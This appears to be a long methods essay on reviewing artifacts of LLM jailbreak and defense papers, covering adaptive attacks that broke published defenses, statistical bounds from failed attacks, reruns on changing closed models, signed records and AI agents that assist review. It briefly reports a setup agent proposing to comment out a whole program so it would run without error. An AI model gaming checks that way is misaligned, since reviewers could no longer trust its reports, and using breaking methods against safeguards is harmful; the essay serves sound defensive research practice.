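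How much attacker effort a defense should have to withstand is debatable. Athalye and colleagues say that making an attack ten times slower adds no robustness, which is right for a model that attackers can download and work on for as long as they like. A chatbot provider can close suspicious accounts, so the effort an attack takes matters more there. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters help stop unsophisticated attackers. Authors can defend that narrower claim if they state how much effort they assume an attacker will make.

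**Refusals of harmless requests.** A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the reviewer also needs to know how often the defense blocks legitimate requests, measured at the same settings as the attack results. Beyer and colleagues note that this test takes little compute because each request needs only one response. The best test requests sound dangerous but clearly aren't, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

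Small error rates matter because most users are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. If one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak, then out of a million messages it will flag 950 jailbreaks and 49,950 harmless messages, so about 98% of the messages it flags will be harmless. Many papers report a single accuracy figure, such as JBShield's 0.95, from which readers can't tell how many errors are missed jailbreaks and how many are harmless messages wrongly flagged.

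**Access for outsiders.** Finally, the reviewer should check whether an outsider can obtain the defense and attack it. Carlini and colleagues ask for the exact trained model used in the paper and a one-line script that runs the full defense on a single input. Authors often provide only the program that runs their whole experiment, which is hard for an attacker to adapt. Nasr and colleagues add that people should be able to interact with the defense easily. The reviewer should also ask for the code of any adaptive attack the authors tried. Critics could not find such code for JBShield.

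### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts on a defense and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%, or 3.6% with the two-sided interval that Beyer and colleagues use. For larger numbers of attempts, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. JBShield's artifact has 50 prompts per attack, so even if the defense blocked every prompt from one attack on one model, the upper bound would be about 6%.

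An attacker can also try 100 times, and with a 3% chance of success on each independent try, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time. So the clean test is compatible with a defense that almost any persistent attacker would beat. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The attempts also have to be independent. If ten people each try ten small variations of one idea, the test may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts, for which the bound is 26%.

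More seriously, the bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Testing one hundred prompts sampled from an old list can bound the success rate of other prompts from that list, but not of an attack designed by someone who has read the paper. The formula would give a bound of 0.02% for the 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so those attempts were neither independent nor alike. They are stronger evidence for the defense than 15,000 failed prompts from a list would be, but they are harder to convert into a bound on the success rate.

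Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test with a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find one quickly.

### Bringing in new attackers

A paper's own attacks can't settle whether its defense works, so a conference could add new attacks to artifact review. It could give reviewers a fixed number of hours to break the defense, hold a public competition, or offer a bounty.

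| | Who attacks | What it means if nobody succeeds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-hours challenge | A few reviewers with the code and paper | People who understood the defense failed within a known time | Reviewers may lack the skill or the motivation |
| Public competition | Anyone who enters during a set period | Many people with different ideas failed under the same rules | Someone has to host the defense and attract good attackers |
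| Bounty | Anyone, while the money is on offer | Little, unless the organizer records who tried and for how long | Attackers may have ignored it |

A fixed-hours challenge fits most easily into a conference schedule. Two reviewers might spend ten hours each, with full access to the code, and publish a note of what they tried. If breaks came at a constant rate, finding none in 20 hours would give a 95% upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 breaks per hour, so a break about every seven hours would still be plausible. That is weak evidence of safety, but the challenge could catch a defense that can be broken in an afternoon, as some can. Carlini, for example, broke the third version of SABRE on the day its authors released the trained model, but he is one of the most experienced people in the field, and a graduate student on an artifact committee might have needed much longer.

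Competitions draw on more people and ideas. Nasr and colleagues ran one with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset of scenarios, the researchers' automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. This comparison favors the participants, because a scenario counted as solved if any one of them succeeded, but a real attacker also has to succeed only once. Few conferences could organize a competition like this for every defense paper.

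Bounties suit defenses that a company is about to deploy, because they can run for months and the company has a reason to pay. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes filters that red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking in search of universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the next version, credits HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, with operational support, and thanks the British and American government AI institutes and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. By the same arithmetic as before, 3,000 hours without a break would give a bound of one break per 1,000 hours. This is much tighter than the bound from a reviewer's 20 hours, provided that the organizer logged the hours and the participants were skilled. However, the bounty's terms may stop participants from publishing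 what they found.

Conferences should add a short challenge to the review of any defense paper that seeks the Reproduced badge, and leave competitions and bounties to the developers of widely used systems. The note from the challenge should state how many hours and what access the attackers had. It should not become a fourth badge, because readers would take that as a certificate of security.

### Why releasing a defense still matters

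The best argument for artifact review of defenses is that other people can refute a defense only if they can get hold of it. On this view, the committee's inability to judge robustness doesn't matter much, because its review ensures that others have what they need to test the defense.

The history mostly supports this. When Athalye's team began, only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete public code, and rebuilding defenses took five times as long as evaluating their security. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues had the code for all 13 defenses they studied and used it to work out where each might fail. SABRE's decisive bug was visible only in the code. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses, including *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025), a prompt injection defense from USENIX Security 2025 whose code had already been released. JBShield's critics could also obtain the defense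 they attacked, because USENIX had made sharing artifacts mandatory by then.

SABRE also shows why the archived copy has to stay fixed. After Carlini's first attack, the authors released three more versions of SABRE's code. The second version added a rounding step that the paper had never mentioned, and the authors said it had always been part of the defense. The fourth removed all such steps, and they said it matched the original experiments. These statements contradict each other. Carlini also got 100% accuracy with the fourth version under a standard attack for which the paper had reported 93%, so that version can't have been the original code. IEEE S&P did not yet review artifacts in 2024. If it had required a permanent copy before publication, there would have been much less dispute about which code was original.

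Access to a working system can sometimes be enough to test a defense. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, including Google's proprietary Model Armor, which they could test without its source code because it is available as a service. However, releasing only the defense can be too little. JBShield's release left out the adaptive attack, so outsiders could not check the paper's best evidence.

These cases support the Available badge much more than the Reproduced badge. Reproducing a defense's results confirms that the archived code is the code behind the paper, which would have been valuable for SABRE, but it provides almost no evidence of how the defense will perform against future attacks. Someone still has to attack a released defense to test it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defenses for every one that set out to reevaluate them. Many defenses may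 therefore be unrefuted only because nobody has tested them.

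## Checking results on models that change or are withdrawn

A closed model runs only on its provider's computers, so researchers who attack one can't keep a copy. By the time an evaluator reruns the attack, the provider may have withdrawn the model, updated its safeguards or moved it to different software. Even if nothing has changed, the model may answer the same prompt differently.

### How long a closed model lasts

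According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its version name. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. However, it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

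*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that review and publication alone may take up much of the time a commercial model is available. The same can happen in security research. Suppose a team attacked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and submitted its paper to the first USENIX Security 2026 cycle, in August 2025. Anthropic announced the model's retirement in October and withdrew it on February 19, 2026, 13 days after evaluators and authors began discussing artifacts. An evaluator who hadn't rerun the attack by then could no longer do so through Anthropic's own service.

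Some models disappear even faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an audit of an experiment on 15 models. Ten of them were gone about ten weeks after the measurements ended.

A request for a withdrawn model produces an error message, but a provider can also redirect requests to a different model without causing an error. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attack script written for 3.7 Flash will still run, but it will measure the success rate on 3.8 Flash. Google has also limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so authors may have access that an evaluator can't get.

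### Unannounced changes

A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

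Safeguards may change more often than models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains away newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If researchers warned such a developer before publishing, their result could become impossible to rerun.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, using the probabilities each model assigned to its next word. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies host for customers. One host, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model instead of renting access to it.

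A dated version of a closed model is supposed to stay fixed, and OpenAI has told customers that it won't make changes that affect a dated version's outputs. Ristea and Mavroudis examined whether outsiders could confirm this from the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration behind them. From March to May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names, four of which were dated versions. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses.

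This doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it may change when a request reaches another machine. But an evaluator can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a rerun reached the system the authors attacked, and OpenAI has left it out of its newer interface.

### Different answers from the same model

The batching tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, temperature being the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of an open-weight model at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. Special software made all 1,000 responses identical, but such software slows a model by about a third, and commercial services don't guarantee repeatable output. In *Quantifying non deterministic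 drift in large language models* (2026), repeated prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs on GPT-4o mini and 9% on an open-weight Llama model.

Providers are now removing the temperature setting. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's interface has rejected any request that specifies a temperature, and Google deprecated the setting in July. To make the original script run, an evaluator may have to delete the line that sets the temperature, which changes the experiment.

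Success rates can be steady even when individual answers vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs on the same software task. Other results vary much more. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-3.5, 30 times, and one measure of its accuracy ranged from 50% to 82%. Authors should therefore run their experiment several times and publish the range, so that evaluators know how much variation to expect.

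The judge's verdicts can also vary from run to run. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had versions of Llama Guard, an open-weight judge, score each jailbreak ten times. When a jailbreak counted only if all ten verdicts were "harmful", success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with one verdict. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero.

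The team goes too far in concluding that published success rates are inflated. The experiment is better evidence that one pass by a randomized judge isn't repeatable. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so the stricter rule rejects many real successes.

The provider of a closed judge can also change or retire it, so the same saved responses might get a different score a year later. An open-weight judge run at temperature zero largely solves this problem, provided it is accurate enough for the task.

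### When an attack stops working

Suppose a team reports in March that its attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests, and an evaluator who reruns it in September gets only two successes. The drop is too large to be chance. The developer may have blocked the attack, or the model may have changed for unrelated reasons. The attack may also never have worked, with the March figure coming from a bug or a lenient judge, or the evaluator may have set up the experiment differently. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that a failed rerun on a fixed system would point to a wrong claim or a difference in method. The evaluator can't draw that conclusion when the system may have changed.

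Angermeir and colleagues examined 69 software engineering studies from 2024 that used OpenAI's models. Only five had artifacts the team could run, and none reproduced completely. One of the five had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. Over 15 reruns, the team's 95% interval was about 46% to 55%. The original study didn't record which version of GPT-4 it used, so the reruns can't show whether its figure was wrong.

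Angermeir's team lists retired models as an obstacle for five of 18 artifacts that had looked complete. Missing files and incompatible software packages were also obstacles, each affecting six.

A later failure is much easier to interpret if the researchers save the right records in March, most importantly the full text of every prompt and response. If the responses recorded as successes turn out to be refusals or useless text, the attack never worked as claimed. If they contain the harmful answers, and the evaluator trusts that they are genuine, the attack did work in March.

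The researchers also need controls to distinguish a fix from an unrelated change. On the same day as the new attack, they run a few older attacks, the unmodified requests and some harmless tasks. The evaluator repeats all of these tests in September. If only the new attack has stopped working, the developer has probably blocked it. If the older attacks fail too but the harmless tasks give the same results, the developer has probably strengthened its safeguards generally. Different results on the harmless tasks suggest that the provider has changed the model itself.

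These are still inferences, because an unrelated update could break one attack and leave the others working. Repeating a small part of the experiment every week would show when the attack stopped working, and the evaluator could compare that date with the developer's announcements. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an automated method that could also help. It searches for inputs on which even tiny changes to a model greatly alter its answers, then keeps testing them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the paper reports tests on 131 services. Only the developer can confirm why a model changed, even when monitoring shows the date.

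### How software vulnerabilities compare

Security researchers can often resolve the same ambiguity for ordinary software by installing an old version. If an attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, the developer has fixed the flaw, perhaps by accident. If it fails on both, the report is wrong or incomplete.

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such reports lead to a working attack. The study sampled 150 vulnerabilities from 2003 to 2024, each with published code or steps that trigger the flaw. Participants with security experience first followed the reports exactly, then tried to fill the gaps by combining reports, repairing code and asking AI models for help.

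| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reproduced from the report alone | 42 |
| Reproduced after extra work | 76 |
| Not reproduced: could not rebuild the environment | 22 |
| Not reproduced: report incomplete | 8 |
| Not reproduced: cause unknown | 2 |

The itemized reasons cover 16 of the 22 environment failures. In six cases the software was closed-source, in eight the vulnerable version of an open-source program was no longer available, and in two the program depended on withdrawn packages.

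Participants eventually reproduced 70% of the 108 vulnerabilities that they could not reproduce at first, so an initial failure was weak evidence against a report. The sample probably makes the field look more reproducible than it is, since Dang and colleagues found no public report of this kind for 79% of known vulnerabilities. Missing environments ruled out only 15% of the sample, although some of the software was two decades old. In the audit of 15 AI models, two-thirds were gone within ten weeks. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but extra effort can often restore old software but not a model that only the provider holds.

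### What each remedy proves

Saving every response for later rescoring is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. Nguyen and colleagues ask authors to publish records of individual attempts and failure rates for different numbers of attempts. Rescoring can prove that the published percentage follows from the saved text, but not that the model wrote the text or that the attack still works.

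Naming a dated model version is a basic precaution, but ten of the 18 artifacts that Angermeir and colleagues inspected lacked one. The date shows only that the original researchers and the evaluator requested the same version. The provider may still have changed filters or standing instructions that aren't part of the model version.

Authors can also run the attack on an open-weight model they have downloaded. Anyone can then repeat the whole experiment, provided the authors archive the weights or record their hash, a short code that changes if the file does. This shows that the method works on that model, but it is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot with its own training and filters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that whether a closed model is acceptable depends on the kind of claim. A paper about how jailbreaks defeat safety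 training could rely on open-weight models alone, but one claiming that a particular product is vulnerable has to test that product.

The provider could rerun the attack itself. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, and it acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access after a shutdown. Rerunning the attack on the original weights is the closest equivalent to installing an old version of a program, but the provider would also have to restore the original filters and instructions. Because the provider has an interest in the outcome, the committee could include some of the March controls in the rerun without telling the provider their results.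 If the restored system gives the same results on those controls, the attack result is more credible.

### Signed records of experiments

Authors could have edited or invented the responses they saved. Keita and Homan want conferences to require signed records, which would make this harder. They call the results "nonrepudiable", meaning that the record ties each published number to an actual run and the authors can't later change or deny it.

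K-Veritas is a tool that produces a signed record of an experiment. Authors add a short command before the one they normally use to start the experiment. While the experiment runs, the tool records its output, hashes the code and measures the computer's activity every second. It then condenses this record into a 64-character code and sends only that code to a separate service, which signs it with a key the authors never hold. Anyone can check the signed report, and changing a single character of the recorded output invalidates the signature.

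The service also logs every run as it ends, including failed ones, and the report states how many runs the authors made and kept. This may be the most valuable feature for attack papers, because authors could otherwise run an attack ten times and publish only the best result. They can still hide runs they make without the tool. Selective reporting may be a more common problem than fraud. A 2009 analysis that Keita and Homan cite found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices.

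A signed record doesn't show that an experiment was well designed. If a judge counts refusals as successes, K-Veritas will still sign the wrong total. Keita and Homan acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system could feed the tool false information.

K-Veritas leaves a larger gap for closed models because they run on the provider's computers. The tool has access only to the text that reaches the authors' machine, and dishonest authors could get that text from a different model or a fake server. K-Veritas looks for faked runs partly by checking whether the computer did as much work as the results imply, but a script that mainly sends requests and waits needs little computing. In the tool's public registry, the record of one 1.8-second evaluation contained too little activity for a related check to be conclusive. For an attack on a commercial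 chatbot, the signature would therefore link the numbers to the authors' script but not prove which model answered.

The provider could close this gap by signing its own responses. In one design that Ristea and Mavroudis discuss, a protected area of the hardware runs the model, commits to its exact weights and configuration, and signs each output. Any change to the configuration produces a different signed report, so an evaluator in September would know that the system had changed since March. The evaluator still wouldn't know why, and couldn't restore the old system. The design also needs the provider's cooperation, special hardware and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services.

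Keita and Homan suggest starting with voluntary records and making them mandatory later, over three to eight years. For attacks on closed models, conferences should first require saved responses and a full count of runs. Both are available now, and they address problems more common than forgery.

### Dating the badge

Angermeir and colleagues checked software engineering papers with ACM's Reusable badge, which is stricter than the Functional badge. A year after the conferences awarded the badge, half of the artifacts didn't meet its requirements. The team couldn't tell whether the artifacts had deteriorated or the original reviewers had been too lenient.

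A badge for an attack on a closed model should state which version the committee tested and when. The committee should run the attack as early as possible, ideally during the "kick the tires" phase, and save the responses. If the provider withdraws the model, the committee will still have evidence it collected itself.

| What the committee observes | Badge it supports | Date or caveat to print |
|---|---|---|
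| The files are in a permanent archive | Available | Date of the archived version |
| Saved responses give the published rate, but the model is gone | Functional, if the attack code runs on another model | Date of rescoring; date the model was retired |
| A rerun on the closed model supports the claim | Reproduced | Model version, settings and dates of the rerun |
| A rerun on downloaded weights supports the claim | Reproduced, for the open-weight result only | Hash of the weights; date of the rerun |
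| The provider reruns the attack on a retired model and shares every response | Reproduced | "Rerun by the provider", with version and date |
| The rerun fails, but saved responses show earlier successes | Functional | "Not reproduced on this date; cause unknown" |

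## What review costs and how much AI agents can take over

Reviewing the artifacts of 200 red-teaming papers for a conference would take evaluators about 3,000 hours, based on the workloads that organizers plan for. AI agents can do some of this work for a few dollars per paper or less. They are already useful for setting up code and spotting errors, but are much less reliable at deciding whether a result holds.

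### Who does the work

Authors have to clean up their code, write instructions, package the data and answer evaluators' questions. *Understanding and improving artifact sharing in software engineering research* (Timperley, Herckis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 153 researchers and found that people who create or review artifacts see little reward for it. One obstacle it identified was the belief that preparing and sharing an artifact isn't worth the effort. Even so, it found 899 artifacts across 1,434 papers from four leading software engineering venues.

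Conferences publish the workloads they plan for artifact evaluators. ASPLOS 2027, a computer architecture and systems conference, tells committee members in *For Reviewers* to expect two or three artifacts in each of two submission cycles. It estimates 10 to 15 hours per cycle, or about five hours per artifact. USENIX Security's *Call for AEC Members* for 2025 planned about two artifacts per member per cycle, and members who helped check availability could ask for fewer full reviews. EuroSys generally gives each member one to three artifacts and aims for three or four reviews per artifact, according to D'Elia and colleagues.

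Five hours may be too low. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) put the work behind the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues at more than eight person-years. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 19 hours for each of the 744 papers, most of which had no code to run. The comparison is rough because artifact evaluators receive a prepared package and can question the authors. Still, a conference should ask its evaluators to log their hours before relying on the planned five hours.

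Evaluators also have less time than they used to. They had 60 days between artifact submission and decision in the main EuroSys round in 2021, but 18 to 20 days in the three most recent rounds. Each volunteer can handle fewer artifacts in a shorter period, so the conference needs more volunteers. The EuroSys committee peaked at 98 members in 2025, according to ACM SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys*.

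EuroSys has two to four artifact evaluation chairs, who recruit the evaluators, assign artifacts and arrange computing time on cloud services. Chairs and evaluators change every year, and few evaluators return. ACM SIGOPS warns that each committee therefore loses much of what the previous one learned.

### What the model queries cost

Rerunning an attack on a closed model costs money every time. The total is approximately

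requests × responses per request × (target cost + judge cost + attacker cost)

where each cost is what one try requires from that model. For a model that charges by the token (a word or piece of a word), it is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The attacker cost applies only when the attack uses a model to write its prompts.

Suppose the target and the judge each cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These round prices are illustrative, and an evaluator should substitute the provider's current ones. With a 500-token prompt and an 800-token response, the target costs 1.35 cents per try. A judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 50 adds about half a cent, for a total of just under 1.9 cents.

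At that price, trying each of 50 requests once costs 94 cents. An attack that tries each request 392 times, the number in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, costs about $368. Running five such attacks against four models costs $7,350. If the target model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the provider bills them as output, all these costs rise fivefold.

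Evaluators on a tight budget should test fewer requests and keep the number of tries per request the same, because a rate measured with fewer tries isn't comparable with the published one.

### A budget for 200 papers

If three evaluators review each paper and each review takes five hours, 200 papers require 600 reviews and 3,000 hours. At 2.5 artifacts per committee member, that takes 240 people. EuroSys needed fewer than half as many at its peak. With two evaluators per paper, the minimum at USENIX Security in 2026, 200 papers require 2,000 hours and 160 people.

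The evaluator hours below follow the conferences' plans. The hours for authors and chairs are assumptions that an organizer should replace with local figures.

| Item | Assumption | Total for 200 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three per paper, five hours each | 3,000 hours |
| Authors | 20 hours per paper | 4,000 hours |
| Chairs | Four chairs, 60 hours each | 240 hours |
| Queries, one try per request | One run per paper at 94 cents | About $190 |
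| Queries, 392 tries per request | One run per paper at $368 | About $73,500 |
| Queries, 392 tries per request | Three runs per paper at $368 | About $220,500 |

The cost of queries depends far more on the number of tries than on the number of papers. Evaluators can also cut it by two-thirds if one runs the attack and the others use the saved responses. They would then learn less about how much the success rate varies between runs, so a second run on a small sample of requests would be worth paying for.

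### Checking a random fifth

A conference could instead review only 40 of the 200 papers, chosen at random. This would take 600 hours and 48 people, saving 2,400 hours.

Most individual errors would go unnoticed. Suppose 30 of the 200 papers contain an error that a rerun would expose. The random check would reach six of them on average and miss the other 24. The 160 teams whose papers weren't checked would also lose the chance to earn a badge and get evaluators' help fixing their code.

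The sample would still give a reasonable estimate of how common such errors are. If six of the 40 papers fail, the estimated rate for all 200 is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Badge statistics can't provide this estimate when authors choose whether to take part. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, examined a random sample of 100 papers from that conference's main track. The team could retrieve code for 87 of them. Its AI agent could find the code that produced every traced result in only 8% of papers.

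Random checks may also make authors more careful. If each paper has a 20% chance of being checked, a group that submits five careless papers has about a 67% chance that at least one is drawn (1 − 0.8^5). This works only if authors submit complete artifacts before the draw and failing the check has a consequence, such as losing a conditional acceptance. Authors would therefore spend as much time preparing as for a full review, and only the committee would save time.

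For red-teaming papers, a sensible compromise is for the conference to require code and saved responses from every team, run inexpensive automated checks on all submissions, and have people rerun a random fifth of them. Teams outside the sample could still volunteer for review, but the conference should report their results separately.

### Getting code to run

Heye and colleagues tested how much of an evaluator's setup work AI could take over. In their system, a small language model first reads a paper and its instructions and predicts whether the code will run. An agent then tries to install and run the code in a container, an isolated software environment. They compared the results with the human verdicts from Olszewski's 2023 study.

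The two stages together agreed with the human verdict on 72% of 126 papers. A program that always answered "does not run" would have agreed on 74%, because Olszewski's team had been unable to run the code for 93 of the papers. The comparison also covered only whether the code ran, not whether its output matched the paper.

The system rejected 24 of the 33 artifacts that ran, so a committee that used it to screen submissions would discard most of the working ones. Heye and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a reliable filter for code that doesn't run. The first stage alone rejects too few artifacts. It approved 124 of 130, including 95% of the working ones, and three of the six it rejected worked.

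The setup agent is more promising. It was tested on 311 artifacts, 82 of which the human team had been able to run. The agent got 23 of those 82 working, or 28%. Some of its failures came from artifacts that needed special hardware or a graphical display. It also reported success on 46 artifacts that the human team had not been able to run. The agent may have repaired some of these, but its reports need checking. During development, it once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would then finish without an error because it did nothing.

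The agent used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the 28% is probably well below what current agents can do. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, agents took an average of 28 minutes to implement each published jailbreak. Developers have also begun training models specifically to replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) presents a relatively small model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training. The training signal came from an automated judge whose scores agreed with human assessments.

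### Finding errors by reading the code

Agents can also look for problems without running anything, which avoids most of the computation. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, tested this on 1,149 machine-learning papers. They collected 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub while trying to use the papers' code. They hid these reports, gave agents the paper and the code, and asked for a ranked list of likely problems. Another language model compared the top ten with the hidden reports.

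The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, found at least one related problem for about 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers in the sample, but it exactly identified only 25% of the individual problems. A related problem might concern the same evaluation program but a different point of failure, so the agent's list is more useful for showing an evaluator where to look than for establishing what is wrong. A run cost $1.26 on average, and the other agents cost between $0.22 and $4.07.

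Every paper in the sample had at least one reported problem, so the 90% doesn't show how the agent would do on an ordinary set of submissions. GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, which may have favored the agent that used the same model. The reported false-positive rate of 3.5% covers only cases where the agent still reported a problem that the authors had already fixed. It doesn't measure how many of the agent's other warnings were wrong.

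Iversen and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code, then challenges its own findings in a separate pass. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 NeurIPS papers with code and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Eleven machine-learning researchers assessed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. They assessed only what the agent reported, so the results don't measure how many problems it missed.

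At the same rate of about seven findings per paper, an audit of 200 papers would produce about 1,400 findings. Checking them at five minutes each would add nearly 120 hours of work for a person. Auditing each paper once would cost about $250 at the average price of the best agent in *ReproRepo*. The extra work seems worthwhile for attack papers, where an agent could compare the paper's definition of success with the code that calculates the success rate. Many of the findings concern missing code or differences between the code and the paper, which authors could fix if they ran the audit before submitting.

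### Deciding on badges

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, built an agent that recommends badges. They first wrote more detailed criteria than ACM provides, defining, for example, how much an evaluator may repair the code before a successful run stops counting. When two of the researchers independently applied a draft of the criteria to 24 artifacts, they agreed on the badges for only 54% of them. The team used the disagreements to clarify the criteria.

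The agent, ArtifactCopilot, then assessed 60 software engineering artifacts. For each one, it recommended no badge, Available alone, Available and Functional, or those two plus Reusable. Its recommendation matched the human decision an average of 71% of the time over three runs. Always choosing the most common outcome would have matched 35% of the time. The agent cost about 13 cents per artifact.

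The agent mostly erred by being too cautious. When it awarded the Functional badge, people agreed almost 99% of the time, but it missed about 29% of the artifacts that deserved the badge. A committee could therefore use the agent's positive recommendations to shorten its work and have people examine everything else. The committee would need to run the agent more than once, since all three runs gave the same badges for only 32 of the 60 artifacts.

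Three general coding agents also did better with the detailed criteria than with ACM's wording. The gain was 11 to 28 percentage points when they also had step-by-step instructions, and smaller with the criteria alone. Conferences could adopt such criteria even if they never use an agent. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because Wu and colleagues also used their criteria to decide which badges were correct.

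In a small trial, eight researchers reviewed artifacts with and without the agent's reports. With a report, they felt more confident, and their decisions agreed with the report in 15 of 16 reviews. Wu and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the reports were consistent with human judgment. But the reviewers may also have deferred to the reports. A conference could test for this by occasionally giving reviewers a report with a known mistake.

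None of these badges requires an agent to obtain a paper's main results. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a task closer to that, in which agents ran the code behind 112 social science papers and rated each paper's reproducibility on a four-point scale. They gave the correct rating 45% of the time, compared with 37% for the best earlier agent, and cost $1.93 per paper. They are still far too inaccurate to decide whether a paper should earn the Reproduced badge.

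### The ICML 2026 reproduction effort

In the summer of 2026, agents attempted to reproduce papers on a much larger scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and the research platform alphaXiv invited people to run coding agents on papers accepted to ICML. For each paper, participants published a "logbook" of the experiments, and an automated judge assessed it claim by claim. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) gives the dates as July 15 to August 2.

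| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,221 |
| Logbooks | 6,816 |
| Papers examined | 2,226 |
| Papers with at least one verified claim | 51% |
| Papers fully reproduced | 266 |
| Papers with at least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Papers with conflicting results from different teams | 242 |

These figures come from the organizers' account, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. By comparison, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for its 2026 edition at NeurIPS.

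Participants also found real mistakes, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimized a different quantity from the one in its theory. Some authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. But further review showed that some of the claimed refutations were wrong.

The 266 papers are 12% of those examined. That figure isn't ICML's reproduction rate, because many of the other attempts were inconclusive, often due to missing artifacts or small-scale tests.

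#### One judge for every logbook

A commenter replying to a post by ProCreations, the participant in second place, counted the results again from the public records. All 6,885 verdicts came from one model, GLM-5.2. The commenter also found 405 cases in which the model had marked the same claim from the same paper as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

This could happen without the judge misreading either logbook. In one example, a mathematical claim covered a range of values, including its endpoint. One participant's agent tested the endpoint and found that the claim failed. Another tested values inside the range, treated a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence, and reported that the claim held. The judge accepted both because each logbook supported its own conclusion, and the commenter said the verdict therefore described the logbook rather than the paper.

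An AI judge that reads one logbook at a time will approve a weak test if the write-up is consistent. Giving it all of a paper's logbooks together would at least expose contradictions between them, which a person could then resolve without reading every logbook.

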